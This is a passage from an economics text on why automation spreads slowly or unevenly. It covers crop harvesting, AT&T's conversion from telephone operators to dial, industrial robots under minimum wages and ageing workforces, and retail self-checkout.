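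The effect peaked after three or four years and lasted for at least 15. The early patents probably covered machines that were almost ready, but that doesn't easily explain the later ones. San also found a stronger effect for tasks that needed more labour, as Hicks would have expected. Weighting patents by later citations lowers the main estimate to 2.3% per point, so some of the additional inventions were minor. Sixteen crops are a small sample, though the result holds under several other ways of counting. Economists have looked for the same pattern in manufacturing patents, but few of those cases have such a clear starting date.

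San found that, among counties in the states that had used braceros, farm values fell most where exposure had been greatest, so more invention did not make up for the lost labour. Patents are also a poor guide to whether a machine will reach the break-even point. Lettuce had the largest share of foreign labour of any crop in the study, yet growers of fresh produce still picked nearly all of it by hand half a century later.

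### The fruit that people still pick

*Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* (Charlton, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) explains why fresh fruit is harder to harvest by machine than canning tomatoes. Machines that shake a tree or vine bruise fruit that shoppers expect to be perfect, and they cannot leave unripe fruit to be picked later. Canning tomatoes only have to survive the trip to the cannery. Growers have also found new guest workers. The number certified under H-2A, the current visa for seasonal farm labour, grew by 250% between 2007 and 2018.

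Even a machine that works may spread slowly. Picking raisin grapes by hand and drying them on trays took about 19 hours of labour a ton. A system dating from the 1960s, in which the grapes dry on the vine and a machine collects them, takes about 4.5 hours, but by 2017 it covered only about 9% of California's raisin acreage. Growers who switch must replant and build new trellises, at about $14,000 an acre. Charlton and colleagues judge the investment worthwhile at 2016 wages, but mechanised picking accounts for only part of the gain. Because the yield also doubles, from two tons an acre to four, harvest labour falls by only about 20 hours an acre, which saves $300 a year at $15 an hour.

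Picking apples requires a robot that can see and grip the fruit. One developer reported in 2017 that its machine picked an apple a second with a single arm, compared with one every 1.5 seconds for a worker on a platform. The robot required trees with flat, narrow canopies and no clusters of fruit. It was not yet on sale in 2019.

The break-even rule gives the most a grower should pay for such a robot. Suppose a picker costs $20 an hour and the harvest lasts 500 hours. An arm that replaces 1.5 pickers saves $15,000 a year. With interest and wear at 23% of the price, the grower could pay about $65,000 for each arm. The costs of running, supervising and repairing it would lower that limit. If the robot could work another 500 hours at a second orchard that ripened later, the limit would double to about $130,000. A robot that bruised much of the fruit would be worth far less.

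## Telephone operators and the dial telephone

AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, waited decades to use a machine that already existed, whereas apple growers in 2019 were still waiting for a robot they could buy. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, reputedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in 1978.

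By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half of its workers were operators, so it had plenty of labour to save. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, give two reasons why AT&T was slow to replace them with mechanical switching. AT&T had built its whole business around operators, so it could not replace them without changing much else. Mechanical switching also paid for itself only in large exchanges, so it reached small towns last, as the equipment improved and the towns grew.

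### How a switchboard worked

Every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at the local exchange. When a light showed that a caller was waiting, an operator asked for the number and joined the two lines with a wire. If she could not reach the other line from her board, she passed the call to a second operator, and sometimes a third had to link two exchanges. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket.

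N subscribers have N(N − 1)/2 possible connections between them, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers, about 50 million for 10,000 and just over a billion for 45,000. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore treat the cost of manual service as proportional to the square of the number of subscribers, so that a city with twice as many subscribers costs four times as much to serve.

The number of possible connections probably overstates the problem, because most pairs of subscribers never call each other. In the industry figures that Feigenbaum and Gross reproduce, telephone companies employed 12.7 people per million calls in 1907 and 12.0 in 1917, although the number of telephones had almost doubled. A rise in the big cities, where a call needed more operators, might not show in a national average. But the second operator added only about four seconds of work to the first one's 12 to 18, since at busy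 times the first handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000. City calls did cost more, and operators there had to learn more exchange names and reach more of the board, but the cost can hardly have risen as fast as the number of possible connections.

AT&T also struggled to find enough operators. Up to 40% left each year, and their replacements had to be trained. AT&T staff warned in a 1930 internal memo that at the current rate of growth the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities. AT&T was partly responsible for the shortage because it had narrow ideas about who could do the job and hired no Black operators until after 1940.

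### Everything that depended on the operator

AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The machines did not match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. For most of its first 30 years, Strowger's invention worked, but not well enough for a network like AT&T's.

Some of the obstacles to dial service had little to do with switching. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by a four-digit number, but they could not enter a name on a dial that had only digits. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three characters of the exchange. Customers needed new telephones and directories, and they had to learn to dial, which some resented. AT&T had to find other ways to time calls, help confused callers and answer emergencies. It also needed equipment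 to pass calls between dial and manual exchanges, because it could not convert a large city all at once.

Feigenbaum and Gross describe the difficulty with a model in which a firm carries out several activities, such as billing and installing lines, and switching plays a part in all of them. The unit cost of each activity is

g = 1 − ½α(s + a) − βm

Here s is 1 if a machine does the switching and 0 if a person does. Similarly, a is 1 if a machine does the activity's own task and 0 if a person does, and m is 1 if s and a are equal and 0 if they differ. The firm saves ½α for each of the two tasks it automates, plus β if machines do both or people do both.

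Suppose α is 0.30 and β is 0.20. The cost is 0.80 when everything is manual. If the firm automates only the switching, the cost rises to 0.85, so it should not adopt the new switch even if the switch is free. If it automates everything, the cost falls to 0.50, but it must pay for all the changes at once.

In the model, a good machine can be useless on its own, but Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate how large β was at AT&T. They use company archives and changes in the telephone workforce of cities with up to 100,000 people. After a city converted to dial, the number of operators fell by more than a third relative to other cities, while the number of clerks and managers rose by roughly a tenth. Electrical engineers became more common and electricians less common. Conversion clearly affected much more than the switchboard, but job counts are not enough to determine how many years of delay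 this caused. Once AT&T had a standard procedure, it needed two or three years to prepare an exchange. The ties between switching and the rest of the business therefore explain the slow start better than they explain the six decades that followed.

### Large cities first

Market size is the better explanation for those six decades. Suppose that converting an exchange carries a fixed yearly cost equal to the pay of ten operators, and that the machine replaces three-quarters of the operators, about what AT&T's engineers expected in large cities. An exchange with 100 operators saves the pay of 75 and comes out 65 ahead. A town with four operators saves the pay of three and loses seven. It should stay manual until it needs 14 operators or until the fixed cost falls to the pay of three. (An AI system that is expensive to build poses the same problem for a small firm.)

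In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended dial service for large cities with several exchanges and manual service for smaller cities. Feigenbaum and Gross used company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the conversions to dial that followed.

| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with at least some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
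| Below 500 | 7% |

Cities that first converted to dial between 1921 and 1925 had an average of 117,000 adults in 1910. The average was 9,000 for cities that converted between 1936 and 1940, and 4,000 for those with no recorded conversion by 1940. The newspaper search may have missed some small towns, but hardly enough to explain differences this large.

Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The Depression slowed conversions and wartime limits on copper almost stopped them, but neither lasted long enough to explain the whole delay. In 1940 more than two-fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas, many of them served by small exchanges where automatic switching equipment saved little. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when its operators finally stopped connecting calls. The same type of equipment therefore broke even decades earlier in some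 places than in others.

The role of wages is less clear. AT&T's records list rising pay and a shortage of operators among the reasons for automating. Yet Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs, a sign that workers were scarce, were no more likely to convert. This is a weak test of the cost argument, because an employment rate is a poor substitute for a wage and the census did not record pay until 1940. In a second study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), they do find that cities with higher incomes in 1940 were more likely to have converted by then. But those incomes were measured after the conversions, so it is unclear whether the higher incomes or the conversions came first.

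Even city size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in whether and when cities converted. Lawrence and Lowell, similar Massachusetts mill towns ten miles apart, converted in 1924 and 1939. AT&T left such decisions to the managers of its regional companies, who made different choices. Someone who correctly calculated when dial service would pay in a town like these could still have been wrong about the conversion date by more than a decade.

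### The small companies that went first

The first companies to use the machine were small, which is odd if it was profitable only in large markets. After the original telephone patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent companies began competing with AT&T or serving places it did not. A few of them adopted Strowger's switch years before AT&T did, especially in rural areas.

Even the smallest exchange needed someone at the switchboard whether or not anyone called, and filling one seat day and night took three and a half people working 48 hours a week. Many villages could not justify this and had no telephone service at night. For them, a machine that provided service around the clock could be worthwhile even if it was no faster than a good operator. Labour cost per call was high in tiny exchanges, where the operator was mostly idle, and in big cities, where calls passed through several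 operators. It was lower in mid-sized exchanges, where a few operators were kept busy.

Some small companies also served cities. In 1904 AT&T's engineers studied Strowger equipment that independents were using in Chicago, Dayton, Grand Rapids and two Massachusetts cities. A new company in such a city could order dial telephones from the start because it had no large existing workforce of operators. AT&T refused to connect most rivals to its network, so those rivals had less need for equipment that worked with manual exchanges. This explanation is partly conjecture, but it fits the model, in which changing one part of an existing system is harder than building a new one from parts that work together.

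### Whether monopoly caused the delay

A settlement with the Justice Department in 1913 left AT&T a regulated monopoly in most of its markets. Regulators set its prices to allow a certain return on its capital, so if AT&T cut its wage bill, it might have had to pass the saving on to customers. On this view, AT&T was slow to automate because it had little to gain from replacing operators.

Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation of this kind encourages a company to buy machines, because a company with more capital can justify higher prices. Newspapers of the time show AT&T's subsidiaries asking for rate increases to cover the cost of dial equipment. Other countries took just as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while in Australia the dates were 1912 and 1991.

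The foreign comparison answers only half of the objection. Britain and Australia had state-run telephone services rather than a regulated private company, but those services were monopolies too. Feigenbaum and Gross concede that they can't observe what competition would have done, but they suspect it would have slowed automation, because rivals would have split the customers and left each company with less to gain from a large investment. They cite a study of cement makers, in which plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns. However, the American companies that automated first were AT&T's competitors. Monopoly may well have delayed automation by some years at the beginning, but it doesn't explain why AT&T then converted cities the size of Chicago long before small towns.

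### What happened to the operators

The number of telephone operators kept rising during the first decade of conversions, from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, because the network was growing fast. By 1940 the number had dropped to 153,000. Within a city, the change was abrupt. Technicians cut the wires to the old switchboards, usually around midnight on a Saturday, and by morning callers were doing part of the operators' work themselves. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The operators who remained handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and tended to be older.

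Feigenbaum and Gross wanted to find out what became of the women who lost their jobs, but many had married and changed their names between censuses. They used family trees that people had built on a genealogy website to link the women's census records, and followed about 27,000 operators for ten years. They compared operators in cities that converted with operators in cities that did not, and with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

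Without a conversion, the operators were about 25 percentage points more likely than these neighbours to be working as operators ten years later. Conversion reduced that gap by about 8 points, or a third. Women over 25 lost most, as they were about 7 points less likely to be in any job and few found other work in the telephone industry. Former operators of all ages who were still working had moved into occupations that paid about 5% less, on average, than those of operators in unconverted cities. This measure uses each occupation's typical pay in 1940, so it misses pay cuts within an occupation.

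In a survey from the time, the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor interviewed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many of the 78 had spent time out of work and earned less afterwards.

### The women who would have become operators

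Telephone operator had been one of the most common first jobs for young women. Feigenbaum and Gross compare women aged 16 to 25 before and after conversion to dial in 261 cities, and use about 2,600 cities that had not converted by 1940 to account for national trends. They restrict this analysis to white, American-born women, who held nearly all the operator jobs. The share of this group working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job did not change.

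Overall employment rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.8 to a rise of about 0.9, so the data can't quite rule out that every lost operator's job left one more young woman without work. But the case for a recovery is stronger than this range suggests, because Feigenbaum and Gross can see where the new jobs appeared. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Some shares had to rise when another fell, but if the would-be operators had spread out in proportion to existing jobs, secretarial work would have gained only 0.18 points and restaurant work 0.06.

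Teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less than the telephone company, while women in their early twenties more often became typists or secretaries at similar pay. Most of the additional secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. In the working-paper version, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) also counted job advertisements and found about 20% more of them for typists and waitresses after conversion, but no increase for stenographers or secretaries.

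Cheaper telephone service can't have created the new jobs for young women, since conversion to dial usually brought higher prices and saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring so many. If the women had instead found jobs by accepting lower pay, wages should have fallen. The 1939 data show no clear fall, though they are too imprecise to rule out one of 10%.

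Young women also had time to prepare, because the company announced conversions well in advance and girls still in school could learn to type instead. This helped only if employers were hiring, and young women's employment did fall after the switch to dial in the cities that the Depression hit hardest.

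## Industrial robots, minimum wages and ageing workforces

AT&T's records leave it unclear how much operators' pay influenced the switch to dial. The evidence on industrial robots is better, because economists can compare neighbouring factories under different wage laws and trace what machine makers invent. It shows that firms buy and invent more automation when low-skilled workers become more expensive or middle-aged workers become scarce. But wages are only one reason for buying robots, and China, which buys the most, pays its factory workers much less than the United States, Germany or Japan.

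### What a robot costs to install

An industrial robot is a machine, usually an arm fixed to the floor, that moves along at least three axes and can be reprogrammed for different work. A machine that can only fill bottles is not a robot, even if it needs little help. Typical robots weld car bodies, load parts into machine tools and stack boxes on pallets.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels report in *Robots at Work* (2018) that the average price of a robot in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or by about four-fifths after adjusting for the greater speed and precision of newer robots. The two figures imply that the average robot's quality rose to about two and a half times its 1990 level. A firm benefits from the larger fall only if it can use the extra speed and precision, so for a factory whose robot spends most of the day waiting for parts, the price fell by only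 about half.

Robots are now fairly cheap. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, reports in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) that a year's installations were worth a record $16.7 billion. Factories installed about 540,000 robots in 2024, so the average price was roughly $31,000, though that includes both small arms for electronics and large ones for car bodies.

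The arm also needs a gripper or welding gun, a safety fence, something to deliver each part in the right position, and a program. Many factories hire an integrator, a company that specialises in installing and reprogramming robots. In earlier reports, the IFR estimated that the market for complete systems, including software, accessories and engineering, was about three times as large as the market for the robots alone. At that ratio, these extras would add about $62,000 to the cost of a $31,000 robot.

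Most of the installation has no resale value, and a factory may have to redo it when the product changes. The table spreads the cost of each item evenly over the item's useful life at 8% interest. The assumptions are a ten-year life for the robot and running costs of $7,000 a year.

| Yearly cost | Same product for 10 years | New product every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $4,620 | $4,620 |
| Installation | $9,240 | $34,770 |
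| Running costs | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Total | $20,860 | $46,390 |

If the price of the robot halved again, the first factory would save 11% of its yearly cost and the second only 5%. Cheaper engineering would help both more. This is one reason robots spread early among carmakers, who weld the same body for years, and slowly in workshops that make small batches. It also makes the price of robots a poor guide to the crossing date. The IFR, whose members sell robots, expects easier programming and integration to bring in new kinds of customer, which is plausible.

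### Where the robots are

Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and now have about 5 million in use, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The table shows those installations and robot density, which is the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The densities come from IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas* and, for the United States and Japan, from another IFR release.

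| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | 25,000 | −8% | 449 |
| India | 10,500 | +15% | – |

Robot density roughly follows the cost of labour, as the break-even rule predicts. South Korea is the exception: its density is nearly three times Germany's, though its wages are no higher. As with the spinning jenny, rich countries differ from poor ones in much besides pay, so a ranking of countries can't show that higher wages cause higher density.

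### Minimum wages on either side of a state border

A minimum wage can provide a better test, because one state may raise the cost of labour while factories across the border pay what they did before. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to study US manufacturing from 1992 to 2021. It links confidential census records to customs records and counts a firm as a robot adopter once it began importing robots. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, adds that the sample covers about 240,000 single-plant firms and that the imports come from Japan, Germany and Switzerland.

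In their main comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues match firms in counties along one side of a state border with firms in counties along the other. They find that a 10% higher minimum wage is associated with an 8.4% higher rate of robot adoption, close to the 8% they find when they compare whole states. The result holds after adjusting for a firm's size, age and industry and for state laws that limit the power of unions.

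The 8% is an increase relative to the mean, not a rise of 8 percentage points in the share of firms with robots. If 50 firms in every 10,000 would have adopted robots anyway, a 10% higher minimum wage raises the number to 54. If 500 would have adopted them, the number rises to 540. When few firms have robots, a large percentage effect can therefore involve very few factories. In the first case, even a minimum wage that doubled adoption would leave 99% of firms without a robot.

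A small number of extra adopters is to be expected under the break-even rule, because a wage rise changes the decision only for firms that were already close to buying a robot. Most small factories are probably far from that point because their production runs are too short to justify the installation.

The response is surprisingly large, though, relative to what the law adds to labour costs. Most factory workers earn more than the minimum, so a 10% increase in the minimum might add only 1% or 2% to a typical factory's wage bill. The firms that respond may be those with many low-paid workers, or employers may also raise the pay of people just above the minimum. Some managers may expect further increases during the ten years or so that a robot lasts.

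The border comparison has weaknesses. States that raise the minimum wage may change taxes, energy policy or grants to manufacturers at about the same time, and those changes also stop at the border. The comparison could also understate the effect, because factories on the low-wage side may have to raise pay to keep workers from commuting across. Import records miss firms that buy Japanese robots through an American dealer or integrator. This matters little if such firms are equally common on both sides, but the minimum wage might affect them differently. The sample also leaves out companies with several plants, including the big carmakers, which buy a large share of all robots.

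Studies of other countries make the basic result more believable. *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey* (Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun, 2024) examines Turkey's 33.5% minimum wage increase in 2016. Lichtenberg reports that medium and large firms responded by using more robots, particularly in industries with many blue-collar workers doing routine tasks. Lichtenberg also describes German research on the national minimum wage introduced in 2015, which found that plants where many people did simple, routine manual work were the most likely to respond with robots.

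Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure what happened to the workers. Co-author Robert Seamans says in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the findings do not mean minimum wages are inherently harmful, and he recommends retraining workers whose firms automate.

### What machine makers invent when their customers' wages rise

San's study of harvesting patents suggested that expensive labour leads people to invent machines as well as buy them, but it covered only 16 crops. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) looks for the same effect among 3,236 companies that patent industrial machinery around the world.

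Hémous and colleagues first had to decide which patents concern automation. The wording of a single patent is unreliable evidence, since one inventor may write "robot" where another writes "handling apparatus", so they used the thousands of narrow technical categories into which patent offices sort inventions. They searched about 268,000 European patent applications for terms such as "robot", "numerical control" and repeated uses of "automatic". If more than 48% of the patents in a machinery category contained such a term, which put it in the top 5% of categories, they counted every patent in that category as automation, including patents whose text they did not have.

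To check the method, they worked out which US industries used the machinery. Between 1980 and 1998, routine work declined faster in industries whose equipment came from more automation-heavy categories. This fits the pattern Autor and colleagues had found for computers.

Next they needed the wages that matter to an inventor. A company that makes packaging machines cares less about the pay of its own staff than about the pay of the packers its machines could replace, many of whom work abroad. For each company i, Hémous and colleagues calculate

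customers' wage = Σ (κ × w), summed over countries

Here w is the low-skilled wage in a country's manufacturing and κ is that country's share of the company's market. They estimate κ from where the company filed its machinery patents between 1971 and 1994, giving more weight to larger economies. A company has to pay for a patent in each country, so it seldom files one where it doesn't expect to sell. Using old patents keeps later wage changes from affecting the shares.

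One hypothetical German company has 40% of its market in France and 10% in the United States, and another has the reverse. If low-skilled pay rises by 10% only in France, the average low-skilled wage paid by the first company's customers rises by about 4%, and that paid by the second's by about 1%. Both companies have the same German taxes, universities and engineers, so if the first then patents more automation than the second, conditions in Germany are unlikely to be the reason.

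A 1% rise in customers' low-skilled wages leads to 2% to 5% more automation patents two years later, based on wages from 41 countries. The highest estimates use only foreign wages, which domestic conditions are least able to distort.

Higher pay for graduates has the opposite effect. A 1% rise in customers' high-skilled wages reduces automation patents by roughly 1.5% to 4.5%, probably because engineers and technicians program, install and maintain the machines, so their pay is part of the cost of automation. If installation costs twice as much as the robot, this effect should be large.

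In several of the estimates, the effects of low-skilled and high-skilled wages nearly cancel. In one, a 1% rise in low-skilled wages increases automation patents by 2.7%, and the same rise in high-skilled wages reduces them by 2.6%. Wage growth that raises everyone's pay equally may therefore do little to encourage new automation, which is a difficulty for the simple account in which wages rise and machine prices fall until machines cost less than workers. The incentive to automate is strongest when low-skilled pay catches up with high-skilled pay.

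Hémous and colleagues also check other kinds of invention. If a booming foreign market had raised both wages and the demand for machinery, the same companies should also have patented more machines that save energy or break down less often. Those patents respond much less to wages, and in nearly every calculation the response can't be distinguished from zero. But the estimates are imprecise, and those based on foreign wages are compatible with an effect of 3% or 4%, so a general boom is unlikely but not ruled out.

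Two policy changes suggest that companies patent more automation when their customers' low-paid workers cost more. In the 22 countries where minimum wages could be measured, a 1% rise in customers' minimum wages leads to about 2% more automation patents. Between January 2003 and January 2005, the German government put into effect the Hartz reforms, which cut long-term unemployment benefits and made low-paid jobs cheaper for employers. Foreign companies that sold more in Germany then patented less automation than other foreign companies. They also patented less automation relative to their own other machinery patents.

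The German effect is suspiciously large. Between 2005 and 2010, automation patents grew by about 27% less for a company with a tenth of its market in Germany than for a company with none. Hémous and colleagues consider this consistent with their main result, because low-skilled pay in Germany fell by 12.3% relative to high-skilled pay, compared with the rest of the world. But because only a tenth of the company's market was in Germany, the relative wage facing its customers would have fallen by about 1.2%, which should reduce patents by about 3% on their estimate. Something else, perhaps the recession of 2008 and 2009, probably contributed to the difference.

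Invention can also have longer-lasting effects than adoption. Once every factory that could use a robot has one, higher wages don't increase robot sales any further, but each new invention gives other inventors something to build on. Hémous and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled pay had been 10% lower from 1995 to 2009. Automation's share of machinery patents rose by 4.3 percentage points, and more than half of the increase came from companies building on earlier inventions.

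### Countries short of middle-aged workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, argue that ageing causes a shortage of factory workers, even without any change in wage law, because physically demanding production work falls mostly to people under about 55. As the workforce ages, fewer people can do such work and their labour becomes more expensive. Firms in the model follow the same break-even rule as before, using a machine for a task when W/A > P, where W is the wage of these workers, A is their productivity relative to the machine and P is the yearly cost of the machine.

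Acemoglu and Restrepo measure ageing as the rise in the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55, and compare it with the growth in robots between 1993 and 2014. In countries where the ratio rose by 10 percentage points more, industry added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3. Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. They calculate that the gap in robot adoption between the United States and Germany would be half as large if the United States had aged as Germany did.

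Automation could itself affect ageing through migration, for example if young people left places where robots had taken the factory jobs. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predict each country's ageing from its past birth rates, which robots cannot have influenced, and get a very similar result. They also find that current and future ageing predicts robot adoption, while past ageing does not. This makes sense because robots last a decade or more, and employers can foresee a shortage of 40-year-olds well in advance.

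Ageing countries import more robots, automatic welding machines and numerically controlled tools, but no more computers or manual machine tools. This is the most persuasive evidence that ageing itself leads countries to automate, because if they were simply richer or keener on technology, they should have bought more of everything. Robot adoption also responds more strongly to ageing in industries that depend on middle-aged workers.

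Still, the comparison relies on a limited number of countries, and three of the most important, Germany, Japan and South Korea, also have large car industries. Germany and Japan are also home to most of the big robot makers. Evidence from within the United States also links ageing to robots, since areas that aged faster have more robot integrators, although an integrator's address is only a rough indication of where the robots are.

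Ageing in one country can also make automation cheaper in another. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that countries that age quickly patent and export more automation equipment. A factory in a country with plenty of young workers can then buy a robot that Japanese engineers developed because of Japan's labour shortage.

### Other reasons to buy a robot

A robot may be worth buying even if it saves no labour. It can place a weld in the same spot thousands of times, which reduces defects and so means less scrap and fewer returns. Firms should therefore compare the robot's yearly cost with the cost of the labour it replaces plus the value of the better output. In electronics, the better output may be worth more than the labour saved.

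Robots also do dangerous work. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites Gihleb and colleagues, who found that robots reduced workplace injuries in the United States and Germany, and Filomena and Principe, who found fewer accidents in Italy, including fatal ones. These findings do not show that firms bought the robots for safety. Where they did, part of the benefit was still lower labour costs, because injuries raise insurance premiums and sick pay.

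Precision and safety can't easily explain the difference across state borders, since similar factories on either side need equally accurate welds. But they may still explain most robot purchases. The studies show that more firms buy robots when labour costs more, but not what share of all robots firms would have bought if labour had stayed cheap.

Wages seem to have little effect on how robot installations change from year to year. In 2025 installations fell in Japan, Germany, Italy, France and Spain, where labour is expensive and the workforce is ageing. They rose by 38% in Brazil, where carmakers bought about three times as many robots as in 2024. The IFR thinks the most likely cause was Chinese car companies building factories there. Companies buy robots when they build or refit a factory, and wages influence how many they install.

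### Why China installs the most

China installed 59% of the world's new robots in 2025, although its factory wages are well below those of the other large buyers, in large part because it has so many factory workers. Its factories have about 2 million robots, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). At a density of 166 robots per 10,000 employees, that implies about 120 million manufacturing employees. Per employee, China has roughly half as many robots as the United States and little more than a third as many as Germany.

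An earlier IFR ranking, reported in Robotics 24/7's *Global robot density hits 162 units, up 118% since 2016*, put China third with 470 robots per 10,000 employees, ahead of Germany and Japan. China dropped to 22nd when the IFR adopted new Chinese labour statistics. Arguments that used the old ranking to show that wages don't matter therefore relied on a large undercount of Chinese workers.

Wages still don't fully explain the new figures. China's 354,000 installations in 2025 come to about 30 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. The United States, with roughly 12.5 million such employees, installed about 31 per 10,000. If wages alone determined how quickly factories add robots, Chinese factories should be adding far fewer per employee than American ones.

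Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Jane Heffner, the IFR's president, credits a national robotics strategy that China began about ten years ago. Government support can reduce what the buyer pays for a robot, so the robot breaks even at a lower wage. Competition among local manufacturers, which supplied 55% of the robots installed in 2025, has probably reduced prices too. China's population is also ageing, and many of its factories were built recently. A company can plan a new factory around robots, much as the new telephone companies of the 1900s could begin with dial equipment, whereas the owner of an old factory has to rearrange a working production line.

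Labour costs mattered in China before that strategy existed. Fan, Hu and Tang (2021), in *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China*, use customs records of imported robots to compare neighbouring cities on either side of provincial borders. Higher minimum wages had a negligible effect on robot adoption from 2004 to 2007, but a much larger and statistically significant one from 2008 to 2012. One explanation is that labour was at first so cheap that even a large increase left robots too expensive, while a few years later many firms were close to the break-even point. But a stricter labour contract law introduced in 2008 also made workers harder to dismiss, which may have made employers more sensitive to a rise in the minimum wage.

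## Fast-food kiosks, self-checkout and hand car washes

Cashiers and car washers earn less than most factory workers, so a higher minimum wage adds proportionally more to their employers' costs. If minimum wages lead factories to buy robots, they should have at least as strong an effect in shops and restaurants. But whether a machine saves money there often depends more on theft or how busy the site is than on a dollar or two of hourly pay. Some retailers have also reversed automation by replacing self-checkouts with cashiers, and in Britain hand washing took most of the car-wash trade from machines.

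### The cost of self-checkout

At a self-checkout, customers scan and bag their goods and pay. At an ordering kiosk, they enter the order that a cashier used to type, while staff still cook and serve the food. Much of the saving therefore comes from moving work to customers. The firm doesn't pay for their time, so it can ignore the extra work unless they dislike it enough to shop elsewhere.

Theft and missed scans can cancel out the savings from self-checkout. Suppose a supermarket spends $80,000 on four machines. With interest at 8%, wear at 15% and $6,600 for maintenance, they cost $25,000 a year. They save 3,000 hours of cashiers' work a year at $20 an hour, after subtracting the hours of an attendant who clears errors. The store therefore gains $35,000 a year before any extra losses. If $2 million of sales pass through the machines, extra theft and missed scans worth 1.75% of those sales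 would eliminate the gain. A 10% rise in labour costs would make the machines worth $6,000 more a year to the store, the same as reducing losses by 0.3% of sales.

Self-checkout spread quickly. It handled 30% of transactions in 2021, almost double its share in 2018, according to an industry survey cited by Fortune (2023). Several chains then cut back. Dollar General, the largest US dollar-store chain, paid for a study of how often the machines failed to work properly for shoppers (Selyukh, 2024, *Some big retailers reverse course and scale back their use of self-checkout*). In March 2024 it announced that it would remove self-checkout from 300 stores and convert some or all of the machines in 9,000 others (Fortune, 2024). By that summer it had removed the machines from about 12,000 stores and limited self-checkout to five items in the rest (PaymentsJournal).

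Target limited self-checkout to ten items in most of its stores. Booths, a grocery chain in northern England, removed the machines from most of its shops. Walmart took them out of a few stores, but in late 2023 it was still adding more than it removed.

Retailers mostly say they are cutting back self-checkout to please customers, and they generally deny that theft is the reason, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Retailers rethinking self-checkout strategy*. But the 300 stores Dollar General chose for its cutback were those with the most theft, Fox Business' *Target among growing list of retailers dialing back self-checkout* notes. Doug McMillon, then Walmart's chief executive, was more open, calling missing stock a cost when he explained why a few stores would lose their machines, Radio-Canada reports. Carpenter (2024), in *Is self checkout on the chopping block?*, concludes that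 hiring cashiers, even at higher wages, now costs less than losing goods to thieves. She writes for a kiosk trade publication, which has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Retailers had found that the machines cost more than they expected, by an amount that varied from store to store, while cashiers had not become cheaper. A chain can therefore be right to keep self-checkout in one town and remove it in the next, even if it pays cashiers the same in both.

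### Minimum wages and ordering kiosks

Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, studied how minimum wages affected all low-skilled work in the United States. They used a government household survey from 1980 to 2015 and counted a job as automatable if its occupation ranked in the top third for routine work. They then tracked how the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were automatable changed as states raised their minimum wages at different times. A $1 increase lowered this share by roughly 0.4 percentage points. Low-skilled workers in automatable jobs also became more likely to lose their jobs or move to worse ones.

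The survey records jobs, not machines, so an employer who moved routine work abroad would look the same in the data as one who automated it. This matters because some of the largest effects were among older workers in manufacturing.

California's restaurants offer a more direct test. On 1 April 2024 the state raised the minimum wage to $20 an hour at fast-food chains with 60 or more US locations, while other restaurants could still pay $16. The new minimum was about 77% of the state's median hourly wage, according to Altiorem's *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*.

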